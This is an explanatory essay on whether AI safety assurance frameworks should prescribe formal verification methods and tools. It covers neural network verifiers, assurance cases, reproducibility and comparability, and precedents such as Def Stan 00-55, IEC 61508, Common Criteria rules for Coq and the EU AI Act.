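# Should AI safety assurance frameworks prescribe formal verification tools? Choice of method, reproducibility and comparability between deployments

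## What formal verification, assurance cases and reproducibility are

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to determine whether a model of a system satisfies a precisely stated property. An early example is Alan Turing's 1949 proof that a short routine for computing factorials always stops and gives the right answer. He proved a small fact about each instruction, then combined those facts into a proof about the whole routine. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) traces today's program proofs to that style of reasoning and extends it to neural networks, which are programs whose numerical parameters are learned from data rather than set by a programmer.

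Such proofs matter outside computer science because they can inform decisions about whether a system may enter service. An assurance framework is a standard, regulation or published method that sets out what a developer must show before a system is accepted as safe. The developer responds with an assurance case, also called a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A proof can be part of that evidence. Most frameworks let the developer choose the method and tool, and engineers disagree about whether they should. Much of the disagreement is about what a proof result means to someone who did not produce it.

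### What a verifier takes in and returns

A verifier is a program that takes a model of a system and a specification, and returns one of three results: verified, violated or unknown. The specification is the property itself, written in a language with an exact meaning. For a neural network that computes a function f, Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, give the general form:

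x ∈ X ⇒ f(x) ∈ Y

X is a set of inputs, usually infinite, and Y is the set of outputs the engineer will accept. "Verified" means that every input in X leads to an output in Y. A counterexample is an input in X whose output falls outside Y, and one is enough to refute the property. "Unknown" means that the program reached no conclusion, which is not evidence either way. Testing can also find counterexamples, but it checks only finitely many inputs in X, so it cannot establish the property for the rest.

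In practice both inputs are files. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) describes a tool that reads the network in ONNX, a common format for exchanging trained networks, and the specification in VNN-LIB, a language for properties of networks. VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, uses the same two formats. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) explains that a specification file in the competition describes a counterexample rather than the desired behaviour. A tool therefore proves the property by showing that no input satisfies the file, a result it logs as "unsatisfiable".

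Writing the specification is often harder than running the tool. Turing could say exactly what a factorial is. Nobody can say in the same way what it is to recognise a cat, and Albarghouthi regards a proof of full functional correctness as unrealistic for learned systems for that reason. Specifications for networks instead pick out some aspect of good behaviour. For an aircraft collision-avoidance network, one such property is that the network should turn the aircraft right when an intruder approaches from the left. The property that researchers have studied most is local robustness, which requires the network's decision to stay the same for every input within a stated distance δ of a given input x₀:

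‖x − x₀‖ ≤ δ ⇒ N(x) = N(x₀)

where N(x) is the label that the network assigns to x. Goodloe, in *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, calls a requirement "actionable" when engineers can refine it into a specification exact enough to deduce what would count as misbehaviour. Goodloe, who works at NASA, attributes part of the attention that robustness has received to the shortage of other actionable specifications for learned components. A large set of labelled bird photographs is no substitute, because it does not define a hummingbird.

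A verifier is sound if everything it reports as verified is true, and complete if, given enough time, it can verify every true property in the class it handles. *FAME* (2026), a paper on explaining the decisions of neural networks, describes soundness as the absence of false positives and completeness as the absence of false negatives. A sound but incomplete tool may return "don't know" for a property that holds.

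The literature does not use "sound" and "complete" uniformly. Liu and colleagues call a tool sound if the property holds whenever the tool reports that it holds. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) also requires every counterexample to be genuine. The difference matters for tools that compute an outer estimate of the outputs a network can reach. If the estimate extends beyond Y while all the true outputs stay inside, a tool that reports a violation is wrong. Liu and colleagues treat this error as a failure of completeness, so the tool remains sound under their definition, but it is unsound under that of Boetius and colleagues. Two product descriptions can therefore both use the word "sound" and promise different things about a reported violation. Both definitions exclude a false "verified", which is the more dangerous error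 for safety evidence.

They exclude it, at least for the algorithm. *SoundnessBench* (2024), a test suite for verifiers, notes that a program built on a sound design may still contain bugs, which are hard to expose when only one tool claims a proof and no other tool can find a counterexample. Computer arithmetic also weakens the guarantees, though to a lesser degree. LeCates and Wu state that their tool's guarantees, like those of the leading verifiers, hold only up to floating-point rounding, because the program stores its bounds as numbers of limited precision.

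### A network small enough to check by hand

Take a network with one input x between −1 and 1, two hidden units h1 and h2, and one output y:

h1 = max(0, x)

h2 = max(0, −x)

y = h1 + h2

The function max(0, ·) is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, a standard component of modern networks. It leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The specification requires that y ≤ 1.5 for every x in [−1, 1].

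The property holds by a comfortable margin because the network computes the absolute value |x|, which never exceeds 1 on this range. When x is positive, h2 is zero and y equals x; when x is negative, h1 is zero and y equals −x. A verifier has to establish the property by calculation, and methods differ in how much precision they lose in doing so.

Interval arithmetic, the method that needs the least computation, replaces each number with a range and passes the ranges through the network one operation at a time. The input range [−1, 1] gives h1 the range [0, 1]. The range of −x is also [−1, 1], so h2 gets [0, 1] too. Adding the two gives y the range [0, 2]. Because this range includes values both above and below 1.5, the tool can report neither that the property is verified nor that it is violated, so the result is "unknown".

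The slack arises because interval arithmetic treats h1 and h2 as if they could vary independently, although both depend on x. The unit h1 reaches 1 only at x = 1, and h2 only at x = −1. *Verified Real Number Calculations* (2007) calls this the dependency effect and gives a simpler example. For x in [0, 1], interval arithmetic bounds 2x − x by [−1, 2], although the expression is just x. Rewriting it as x makes the bounds exact, but *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) cites a theorem that no ReLU network computing |x| has exact interval bounds on every input range. The theorem is one of a series of negative results in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021). The main result is that for any network classifying just three points, there is a true specification over those points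 that interval analysis cannot prove.

The other remedy is to split the input range, in this case at x = 0. On [−1, 0], h1 is exactly 0 and h2 lies in [0, 1], so y lies in [0, 1]. On [0, 1], h1 lies in [0, 1] and h2 is exactly 0, so y again lies in [0, 1]. Since y stays at or below 1 on both pieces, and together they cover the whole input range, the tool returns verified. This is the simplest form of branch and bound, a search that computes bounds on each piece, discards the pieces where the bounds decide whether the property holds, and splits the rest. Boetius and colleagues note that interval arithmetic combined with repeated halving of the input gives a complete verifier. This does not conflict with the theorems above, which concern interval analysis applied once to a whole range.

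A different family of tools avoids the split by keeping track of x. Instead of bounding a unit by two constants, these tools bound it by straight lines in the input. If the number v entering a ReLU lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then

max(0, v) ≤ u(v − l)/(u − l)

which is the line joining the ends of the ReLU's graph. With l = −1 and u = 1 this gives h1 ≤ (x + 1)/2 and h2 ≤ (1 − x)/2. When the tool adds the two lines, x cancels:

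y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1

The tool returns verified without any search.

| Analysis of the same network | Upper bound on y | Result for y ≤ 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic on the whole range | 2 | unknown |
| Interval arithmetic after a split at x = 0 | 1 | verified |
| Linear bounds on the whole range | 1 | verified |

All three analyses are sound, although they report different results for the same network and property. The results do not contradict each other, because "unknown" means the property may or may not hold. They would conflict only if one tool reported "verified" and another produced a counterexample that was confirmed by running the actual network. But an engineer who had only the interval tool would lack the proof that either of the other two could supply for an assurance case.

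The remaining outcome is a counterexample, which the tool can find if the limit is tightened to y ≤ 0.9. This limit fails near both ends of the range. Splitting at 0 leaves the upper bound at 1, so the search continues. If the tool keeps halving the leftmost piece, the fifth cut gives [−1, −0.9375], where y lies in [0.9375, 1]. Every point in that piece breaks the limit, so the tool can return x = −0.95 as the counterexample. Anyone can check this without trusting the tool by computing y = 0.95 at that point.

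Results can also differ within a single method. Linear-bound tools need lower bounds as well as upper ones, and any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 lies on or below the ReLU. With slope a for h1 and slope b for h2, y ≥ ax − bx = (a − b)x, whose minimum on [−1, 1] is −|a − b|. Equal slopes give the exact lower bound, 0. The slopes a = 1 and b = 0 are also valid but give −1. The same method therefore verifies the true property y ≥ −0.5 with equal slopes but returns "unknown" with the other choice. LeCates and Wu explain that CROWN, a widely used linear-bound method, fixes these slopes by a rule of thumb, while its successor α-CROWN searches for good ones by gradient descent. A rule based only on the range entering each unit would treat h1 and h2 alike and do well here, but only because this network happens to be symmetric.

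Linear bounds are not always the best choice. Baader and colleagues prove that, for any ReLU network that computes the larger of two inputs, even the most precise method that relaxes one unit at a time gives inexact bounds on some input ranges. Engineers can get more precise bounds by using search or by relaxing several units jointly, but both take more computing time.

### Assurance cases

Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, divides an assurance case into a claim about the property at stake, evidence about the system's design and construction, and an argument that the evidence is sufficient for the claim. The argument distinguishes assurance cases from older practice, in which developers supplied the evidence a guideline listed and the guideline's committee did not write down why that evidence was sufficient. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community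 Standard* (2021) adds that a case concerns "a defined application in a defined environment". A safety case is an assurance case about safety, although *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025), on automated vehicles, argues for keeping a separate name for the argument itself, so that people don't mistake a collection of test reports for one.

Suppose the small network corrects the steering of a vehicle. A case with a proof as its evidence could be three lines long:

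- Claim: the steering correction never exceeds 1.5 degrees anywhere in the vehicle's operating domain.
- Argument: the correction in degrees equals y, and x always lies in [−1, 1] in that domain, so a bound on y for all such x is a bound on the correction.
- Evidence: a verifier's record that y ≤ 1.5 for every x in [−1, 1].

The operating domain is the set of conditions under which the developer has designed the vehicle to work and the authorities permit it to. The proof establishes the third line to the extent that the verifier can be trusted. The second line states that the steering hardware applies y unchanged and that the sensor never delivers a value outside [−1, 1]. No verifier examined these two statements about the physical vehicle, so support for them has to come from inspection, tests or a component that clips the sensor reading. The second line also assumes that the network in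 the vehicle is the network in the file.

Rushby distinguishes between deductive steps, where the premises make the conclusion certain, and inductive steps, where they only support it strongly. The step from the bound on y to the bound on the correction is deductive, but accepting its premises is inductive. Rushby expects every realistic case to contain inductive steps, and concludes that an assurance case cannot deliver unequivocal proof, even when some of its evidence is a proof.

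Practitioners often draw the argument as a diagram. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), the claim becomes a goal, the reasoning that breaks it into smaller goals becomes a strategy, and the verifier's record becomes a solution. The diagrams make a large case easier to follow, but Rushby complained in 2015 that parts of the notation had no defined meaning, and *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) still finds its semantics largely informal. Readers may therefore interpret the diagram differently even when the formal proof supporting it has one precise meaning.

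A precise claim helps with some of this. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) calls for a top claim that identifies the versions of the system and model, the tasks, the machine's tools and physical form, its operating domain, who has authority over it, and the criteria for acceptable risk. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), also ties its top claim to a defined environment. These details matter because a case is about a deployment, meaning one system in service with its own hardware, software build, settings and operating conditions, so two vehicles of the same model can be two deployments.

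### Repeatability, reproducibility and comparability

A person who relies on a proof result may want to know that it would come out the same way again, which can mean several things. Repeatability means that the same team, using the same tool and set-up, gets the same result again. Reproducibility means that an independent team, working from the recorded inputs, gets the same result. Comparability means that results from two deployments mean the same thing, so an assessor can judge one against the other.

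Other fields define the words differently. In metrology, the science of measurement, the international vocabulary uses "reproducibility" for measurements repeated in different places, by different operators and with different measuring systems. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional society of computer scientists, uses it when a different team repeats the work with the same set-up, and uses "replicability" when a different team repeats it with a different set-up. Until 2020, the ACM used the two words the other way round.

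Whether the steering network's result is reproducible depends on the definition. An independent team that reruns the interval tool on the same files gets the same bound, 2, and the same result, unknown, as the developer, so the result is reproducible in the ACM's current sense. A metrologist would regard the verifier as the measuring system, and replacing it with a linear-bound tool changes the result from unknown to verified, so in that sense the result is not reproducible. If a framework required "reproducible" proof results without defining the term, a developer would not know whether a second tool has to give the same result.

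Even the modest version of reproducibility, in which a new team reruns the same tool, depends on a good record. The competition that Kaulen and colleagues report illustrates what such a record contains. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The time limit belongs in the record because a search that stops too early returns "unknown" on a property it would have verified with more time. The organisers required scripts that install and run each tool automatically, and let teams choose among three types of rented machine, two with a graphics processor and one with 64 virtual processor cores and no graphics processor. For most tools, the report lists a commit, which identifies the exact version of the source code. The developers of α,β-CROWN, the winning tool, keep a separate copy of their code solely to reproduce their competition results. Several entries depended on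 commercial software, such as the Gurobi optimiser or MATLAB, so an independent team would need licences to rerun them.

Verification results can be correct and reproducible but still not comparable. Suppose vehicles A and B carry the same steering network, but A's developer states the input range as [−1, 1] and B's developer states it as [−0.5, 0.5]. Both run plain interval arithmetic with the same settings. On A the result is unknown, as before. On B each hidden unit has the range [0, 0.5], the bound on y is 1, and the tool returns verified at the first attempt. An assessor who compared only these results would rank B above A, even though the networks are identical and B's proof covers half of A's input range. Rerunning the tool on both vehicles would confirm both results without revealing this difference. Units can cause the same problem if x = 1 stands for a large sideways drift on one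 vehicle and a small one on the other. Metrologists count results as comparable only when they trace back to the same reference. For a proof, the closest equivalent is the specification together with the physical meaning of its variables.

### Four levels of prescription

Frameworks differ in how much they constrain the developer's choices. Rushby describes a long shift away from detailed instructions. Early codes instructed engineers to apply practices that had prevented past accidents from recurring, while newer codes in advanced engineering industries focus on what engineers must accomplish. It is useful to distinguish four levels between stating only a goal and naming a specific program.

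| Level | Wording for the steering network | What the developer still chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | "Show that the correction never exceeds 1.5 degrees." | Tests, proof, monitoring in service, or a mixture |
| Family of methods | "Show it by formal verification." | Interval arithmetic, linear bounds, a constraint solver |
| Technique | "Show it by linear bound propagation." | The program, its slopes and its time limit |
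| Named tool | "Show it with this program, in this version, with these settings." | Nothing about the method |

A framework at the objective level specifies the result and lets the developer choose the method. DO-178C, the guideline for software on commercial aircraft, mostly works this way, and Rushby counts 71 objectives for the most critical software. It permits alternative methods if the developer can explain why they satisfy the objectives. Rushby considers this difficult because DO-178C gives no explicit rationale for its own methods that a developer could compare a new one against.

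A rule that prescribes a family of methods limits the kind of evidence a developer can submit. Goodloe's survey of ways to assure learned components treats testing, formal methods and runtime verification (monitoring the system while it operates) as separate approaches, and a framework could require any of them. If it required formal methods, developers would still have many algorithms to choose from. Liu and colleagues sort verification algorithms by whether they compute the reachable outputs, solve an optimisation problem or search for a counterexample, and many tools combine these. Under such a rule, the developer of vehicle A could legitimately set aside the interval tool's "unknown" result and submit the linear-bound proof, because one sound proof is enough.

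A rule at the level of technique names a particular method. DO-178C does roughly this for testing. According to Goodloe, it requires modified condition/decision coverage for the most critical software, which means the tests must exercise every entry and exit point, every outcome of each decision and every outcome of each condition within a decision. (The full criterion also requires tests showing that each condition can change the decision by itself.) A single document can therefore prescribe at different levels for different activities, and the right amount of prescription may differ for each.

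Two programs that use the same verification technique can give different results. LeCates and Wu wrote their tool, Luna, as a new implementation of α-CROWN, which already had a well-established program. They found that the published algorithm leaves open several decisions that affect how tight the bounds are, including how to improve the bounds inside the network while adjusting the slopes. On benchmarks from the 2025 competition, Luna's bounds were comparable to the older program's or tighter. If a property's limit falls between the two programs' bounds, one program verifies the property and the other returns "unknown", even though both follow the technique.

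Only the most detailed level, a named tool with its version and settings, removes that source of difference. The version matters as much as the name. The α,β-CROWN team reports that a new component in its 2025 entry cut total running time by more than half on some hard problems, and under a fixed time limit a gain of that size can change a result from unknown to verified. Hardware and rounding can still cause small deviations. Prescribing the tool in this detail also does not fix the property to be proved. A framework could specify the exact commit of a verifier and still allow the developers of vehicles A and B to state different input ranges, so that the same software would produce proofs of different claims.

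## The case for prescribing methods and tools

The strongest argument for prescription is that it helps assessors, who have to accept or reject results that others produced. If a framework states only an objective, one developer may submit test results for the steering network, another a proof by linear bounds, and a third a proof from in-house software. The assessor then has to judge the methods before judging any of the vehicles. A framework that requires formal verification sets a minimum for everyone by ruling out submissions with only test results. If it also limits the techniques or tools, assessors can learn a few of them thoroughly, including how they fail.

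Prescribing a tool can also stop developers from trying several and submitting whichever result they like. This matters because verifiers can have bugs that make them report a false property as verified. Suppose, using hypothetical figures, that each of ten verifiers has a 1% chance of making this error on a certain false property, and that their errors are independent. A developer who runs all ten has a chance of 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%, of getting at least one false proof, and could submit it without disclosing the other runs. If the framework names one tool in advance, the chance stays at 1%. This argument only works if the assessor cannot see the discarded runs.

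Using the same tool with the same settings also makes results easier to compare, because differences between deployments cannot then come from the tool. The framework would still have to specify which property to verify.

These benefits require different levels of prescription. A framework can set a common minimum by requiring a family of methods, but assessors gain expertise faster if it narrows the choice to a few techniques or tools. Prescription alone can prevent developers from shopping for favourable results only if the framework names the tool, version and settings, which few frameworks do.

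### Def Stan 00-55

The UK Ministry of Defence prescribed formal methods in the 1990s through Defence Standard 00-55, which covered safety-critical software in defence equipment. *The Evolution of Def Stan 00-55 and 00-56* traces the standard from its origins inside the ministry in the early 1980s, through a controversial draft in 1989, to an interim edition in 1991. Bradley (1993), in *Requirements for Defence Standard 00–55*, wrote that the interim edition "mandates the use of formal methods" in a large and influential part of British industry. According to Chapman's *Industrial Experience with SPARK*, this involved a formal specification of the system's behaviour, formal proof about both the specification and the code, fully independent verification and validation, and static analysis, which examines a program without running it. On the scale of four levels, the standard mainly prescribed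 a family of methods, and developers still had to choose a notation and proof tools.

Suppliers objected that the technology of the time could not support so much formality. King, Hammond and colleagues responded in *Is Proof More Cost-Effective Than Testing?* (2000) by describing what they believed was the first project completed under the 1991 standard. The system, SHOLIS, advises a ship's crew on whether a helicopter can safely take off or land, and raises an alarm when conditions exceed permitted limits. Praxis Critical Systems, the software subcontractor, wrote the specification in Z, a mathematical notation, and most of the code in SPARK, a restricted form of the Ada programming language that supports proof.

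Praxis engineers carried out about 150 proofs about the Z specification, mostly by careful argument by hand. For the code, the SPARK tools generated about 9,000 conditions that had to hold for the program to be correct and free of run-time errors. An automatic tool proved 6,800 of them, and engineers dealt with almost all the others using an interactive tool. Proof took 7% of the project's 19 person-years. *Fault Breakdown*, a table of the project's results, gives the shares of faults and effort below. The last column divides the share of faults by the share of effort.

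| Activity | Faults found | Effort | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof about the Z specification | 16% | 2.5% | 6.4 |
| System validation test | 21.5% | 9.5% | 2.3 |
| Code proof | 5.25% | 4.5% | 1.2 |
| Unit test | 15.75% | 25% | 0.6 |

The specification proofs came before the other checks in the table, so the order of the work favours them. Another comparison within the project is more convincing. While the provers worked on the Z specification, an independent team studied the same document to prepare system tests. With similar effort, the provers found 50 faults and the test writers found four. King and colleagues attribute the difference to how deeply a prover has to understand a specification. However, they had not analysed how serious the faults were, and three of the paper's four authors worked for Praxis, which owned the SPARK tools.

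SHOLIS shows that suppliers could meet the standard, at least for a single program running on a single processor. King and colleagues doubted they could have achieved as much on a heavily distributed system. Testing found faults in two small but critical calculations where the SPARK proof model could not represent rounding precisely enough.

The project gives less support to the argument about expert assessors. A separate verification team within Praxis reviewed a sample of the Z proofs and found only typographical errors, but the customer reviewed none of the proofs. Requiring a method does not by itself give the customer people who can assess it. The SPARK proofs were at least easy to rerun. Chapman later estimated that newer computers could reproduce all of them overnight.

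### The cost of asking for proof late

A developer who knows the required method from the start can design for it. Learning of it late can be expensive, as it was for Sizewell B, the first nuclear reactor in the UK with a programmable primary protection system. The American company Westinghouse had developed the system's roughly 100,000 lines of software without a formal specification. The UK regulator, the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, decided that the software had to be formally verified.

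*The development and deployment of formal methods in the UK* (Jones and Thomas, 2020) describes how analysts translated the design documents into mathematics by hand and wrote a program to convert the code into the input language of MALPAS, a static analysis tool. The work lasted from January 1989 to 1993 and cost £7 million, and the team grew to more than 80 people. A review by Nuclear Electric attributed the high cost largely to the manual translation and concluded that developers should plan for such analysis during design wherever possible. That conclusion supports stating the required method early, whether in a general standard or in an agreement about one system.

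But developers who know about a requirement can still act on it too late. Chapman describes an embedded control system at the highest safety integrity level whose developers chose SPARK to satisfy the regulatory requirements. They generated the code automatically with a design tool and planned to convert it to SPARK after testing. The generated code broke some of SPARK's rules, so the team had to change it late in the project, when using SPARK could no longer improve the design. The integrated system did not meet its requirements.

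Developers who are free to choose their methods may also abandon one that works. From the early 1980s until 1993, IBM worked with the University of Oxford to apply Z to CICS, a large transaction-processing product. The work won a Queen's Award, and the results indicated that Z caught more problems early and left fewer overall. Yet Jones and Thomas report that when former participants held a reunion in 2011, they found little trace of Z at the IBM laboratory. Its supporters had moved to other jobs, and less sympathetic managers chose the methods for later releases. An external rule might have kept Z in use, although rules can lose their supporters too.

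### Why the ministry dropped the standard and then reissued it

The second edition of Def Stan 00-55, published in 1997, extended the standard from safety-critical software to all safety-related software. Part 1, the Ministry of Defence's *DEFSTAN 00-55(PT1)/2(1997)*, had separate clauses on selecting methods, languages and tools, and a section on software at different integrity levels. According to Escher Technologies, which sells verification software, the standard called for a development process of formal specification and design, structured design methods, static analysis and dynamic testing.

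Def Stan 00-55's formal-methods edition became officially obsolete on 29 April 2005, according to *Re-Issuing Def Stan 00-55* (Jolliffe, 2014). It was replaced by a new edition of Def Stan 00-56, a goal-based standard under which developers demonstrate how they have achieved safety and support their claims with evidence. The change matched the wider shift towards objectives that Rushby describes. The current edition of 00-55, the Ministry of Defence's *Requirements for Safety of Programmable Elements (PE) in Defence Systems* (2021), suggests two likely reasons for the change, although it was published much later. The ministry prefers civil standards where possible, and a formal-methods mandate specific to defence fits badly with that policy. It also wants the standard to be "technology agnostic", which is difficult if the text prescribes methods suited to one generation of software.

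According to Escher Technologies, the goal-based standard still called for analytical evidence to provide the primary argument, and its guidance called for rigorous analysis, automated where possible. But it did not explain in detail how to build a software safety case. Suppliers turned to civil standards such as IEC 61508 and DO-178C, and otherwise often used the 1997 edition of 00-55, although it no longer had official force.

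Jolliffe explains that the ministry had tried several times to produce guidance for software suppliers under 00-56, without success, while 00-55 remained one of the most downloaded defence standards. The ministry decided to reissue 00-55 because it wanted clarity and consistency in buying safety-related software. Defenders of prescription can reasonably cite this as evidence that a goal alone gave buyers and suppliers too little direction. The download figures show demand for instructions, but they don't show whether the instructions made software safer.

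The demand for clearer direction led the ministry to set a preferred route to compliance in the 2021 edition, but not to mandate proof again. That route is recognised good practice, applied through an established open standard. A contractor may propose something else but has to justify it.

### Graded tables in industrial and rail standards

Civil standards had long used defaults of this kind. Part 3 of IEC 61508, the general standard for the functional safety of electronic systems, has tables that grade software techniques for four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the most demanding. In the 2010 edition's table on software verification, formal proof has no recommendation at SIL 1, is "recommended" at SIL 2 and SIL 3, and is "highly recommended" at SIL 4. A developer who omits a highly recommended technique is expected to record the reasons and agree them with the assessor.

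The entry for formal proof specifies only a family of methods, leaving the proof technique and program open. It is less binding than the interim 00-55, but it still helps the assessor, because the table provides a fixed list to work through and the developer has to explain any departure from it.

The rail standard EN 50128 used similar tables. Its 2011 edition highly recommended formal proof at SIL 3 and SIL 4, but it also listed approved combinations of techniques. For verification at those levels, a developer could combine several compulsory items with one of formal proof, static analysis or software error effect analysis. A signalling system could therefore comply at SIL 4 with or without a formal proof. EN 50716, which replaced EN 50128 in 2023, keeps the graded-table format. Such tables secure a common minimum of activity, but an assessor who knows only that two systems comply at SIL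 4 can't tell whether their evidence is of the same kind.

### Common Criteria and the rules for Coq

The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, has more detailed rules. It defines seven evaluation assurance levels and requires formal methods only near the top. At level 6, the developer must provide a formal model of the product's security policy. Level 7 adds formal descriptions of the product's functions and high-level design. These requirements also prescribe a family of methods rather than a particular proof tool.

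General wording can still leave a developer with very little choice. The top level of ITSEC, a European predecessor of the Common Criteria, required the definition of a programming language to "define unambiguously the meaning of all statements" in the source code. Chapman judged that SPARK was almost certainly the only industrial-strength language that met that level's requirements. Chapman worked for SPARK's supplier, so the judgement is not independent, but if it is right, the clause came close to prescribing a product without naming it.

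France has official rules for using one named tool, the proof assistant Coq (since renamed Rocq). Engineers use Coq to write definitions, theorems and the steps of proofs, which the program then checks. ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency, and Inria, a public research institute for computer science, wrote *Requirements on the Use of Coq in the Context of Common Criteria Evaluations* (2021). The document does not require developers to use Coq, but it sets rules on versions, settings and even coding style for those who do.

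In Coq, a central part of the program called the kernel checks the finished proof, however it was found, so a mistake in the search should not let a false theorem through. But a plugin can alter data after the kernel has checked it, and Coq normally trusts files that it has already compiled, even if someone has tampered with them since. The rules therefore divide the work between developer and evaluator.

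| Risk | What the developer must do | What the evaluator checks |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs in Coq | Start with the latest release and record the version | Whether known critical bugs affect the proof |
| Outside libraries | Identify them and supply them with the proof | Any library that the French certification body does not already know |
| Unfinished or unsafe proofs | Avoid commands that accept a goal without proof, and leave the type-checking safeguards on | The compiled files, using a separate program called coqchk |
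| Hidden axioms | List the logical axioms used, all from approved parts of the standard library | What the key theorems assume, using a command that lists unproved constants |
| Theorems about empty types | Prove that each user-defined type has a member, or justify the omission | That the main theorems do not quantify over types without such a proof |

The evaluator also has to confirm that coqchk covered the main theorems. If coqchk finds an inconsistency, any evaluation task that depends on the affected model fails. If coqchk never finishes, the evaluator notes that in the technical report.

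Empty types matter because any statement about every member of an empty type is automatically true. ANSSI gives the example of a definition of binary trees in which every tree must contain two smaller trees. Nobody can build such a tree because there is no smallest tree to start from, so a developer could prove that every such tree is secure without proving anything useful.

Contradictory assumptions are equally dangerous. Suppose the steering network's developer assumes in Coq that x ≤ 1 and, elsewhere in a long file, that x ≥ 2. No number satisfies both, and any statement can be proved from a contradiction. The developer could therefore prove both y ≤ 1.5 and y > 1.5, and the kernel would accept both proofs because each follows correctly from the assumptions.

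To show that the hypotheses do not contradict each other, the developer has to supply a model in which they all hold. In ANSSI's example, a system merges access permissions, and a merged permission must authorise an action exactly when at least one of the originals did. The model represents permissions and actions as whole numbers. A permission authorises every action whose number is no greater than its own, and merging two permissions keeps the larger number. The model does not resemble the real product, and the rules do not require it to. It shows that the hypotheses are consistent, but not that they are true of the product.

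Many of the remaining rules make the proof easier to read, for example by requiring consistent names and brackets in the main theorems. According to *The use of Coq for Common Criteria Evaluations* (2020), the guidance also aims to make such proofs easier to evaluate and to clarify what is expected of developers and evaluators. It lets evaluators accumulate knowledge as well, because they can reuse a full review of an outside library in later evaluations. This saves work only if several developers use the same tool.

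Even these rules do not make two results comparable. Coq had a new release every six months when the guidance appeared, so two projects that each started with the latest release could use different versions. More importantly, the guidance governs how developers state and check their theorems but leaves the choice of security property to other parts of the evaluation. ANSSI's *Requirements for tool-based static code analysis in security evaluations* (2025) covers a different kind of tool-based evidence.

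### Vague requirements and the EU AI Act

For AI, the argument for prescription is often about cost and fairness. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A cautious developer may take this to require proofs, while a competitor relies on a modest set of tests. Both have to pay for advice on what "appropriate" means, which is a heavier burden for small companies. National authorities enforce much of the Act and may accept different interpretations. This is a prediction about enforcement, but the British experience with 00-56 makes it plausible, since suppliers went back to an obsolete standard when the current one gave them too little detail.

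The Act itself sets an objective and does not require formal verification. It leaves technical detail to harmonised standards, which the European standards organisations write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has published the reference to such a standard, a provider who follows it is presumed to conform to the requirements it covers, though the provider may still show compliance in another way. A harmonised standard that named a verifier would therefore create a strong default, much like a technique table, but not an absolute obligation.

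A separate international standard, ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023), covers formal methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks. It guides developers in selecting, applying and managing these methods but does not require a single verifier. Article 15 also directs the Commission to work with metrology authorities and others to encourage benchmarks and ways of measuring accuracy and robustness.

That measurement work matters more for comparability than naming a tool. Someone still has to specify what "appropriate" robustness means by choosing the distance δ and the inputs around which robustness must hold.

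## The case for leaving the choice open

If a safety property matters more than the tool used to prove it, a framework gains little by prescribing the tool and may lose something. A framework that leaves the choice open lets the assessor judge the evidence on its merits, whether it came from a verifier, a test rig or both.

One reason to leave the choice open is that verification tools change faster than standards. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, formed a joint committee on AI in 2019. The committee's presentation, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the target for its main standard. A committee that named a verifier in 2019 could not have chosen α,β-CROWN, which did not exist yet but had the highest overall score at VNN-COMP by 2022. A framework could list its approved tools in an annex that is easier to revise, but someone would still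 have to evaluate new tools and withdraw any with serious bugs.

Systems also differ too much for one tool to suit them all. In *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Cofer (2023), of the avionics manufacturer Collins Aerospace, sorts possible uses of neural networks in aircraft by complexity and criticality. A network that measures fuel takes a few sensor readings with known limits, while one that guides a landing may have to interpret camera images. Cofer thinks developers could rule out unintended behaviour in simple networks, even at the highest criticality, by using formal methods, traditional mathematical reasoning or extremely dense test data. Cofer does not expect complex networks to meet the same objectives yet. The presentation's eight-entry "toolbox" includes verifiers such as Marabou, but also monitors that detect unfamiliar inputs and a technique that rounds each input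 to a point in the training data.

Even on a small network, the useful property may be one verifiers do not usually handle. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes a design that requires full agreement with a policy at every point of a grid covering the inputs. According to the paper, researchers have used formal verification to give strong guarantees for selected properties, but have not applied it to that problem. A rule requiring a neural network verifier would make the developer prove something other than what the design depends on.

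Leaving the choice open also means that the developer, who usually knows the system best, has to defend the method. If a regulator names a tool and the tool misses a hazard, the developer can answer that it followed the rule. The regulator would also have to defend the tool for systems that did not exist when the tool was chosen.

A fixed list can also encourage developers to satisfy the list instead of making the system safe. Suppose a rule required proofs of local robustness around 100 test images. A network that gave every image the same label would pass for any distance δ, because its decision never changes. Nobody would submit such a network, but a developer under pressure to pass could give up accuracy that matters more for safety. Goodloe describes strong evidence that image classifiers can be robust to adversarial changes or accurate, but not both. Khlaaf and Ryan, in *Verification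 of the learned model*, find it unclear which claim in an assurance case a proof of robustness around single points would support.

### How a proof earns credit in aviation

DO-178C shows how an open framework can allow proof without requiring it. Rapita Systems, which sells software testing tools, counts 43 of the guideline's 71 objectives as related to verification. A developer who wants to meet some of them by proof can follow DO-333, the formal methods supplement published with DO-178C in 2011. *Formal Methods Tool Qualification*, a NASA project summary, explains that the supplement lets applicants earn certification credit for formal methods without justifying them as an alternative method. DO-333 therefore removes the difficulty Rushby saw in justifying alternatives, but only for formal methods.

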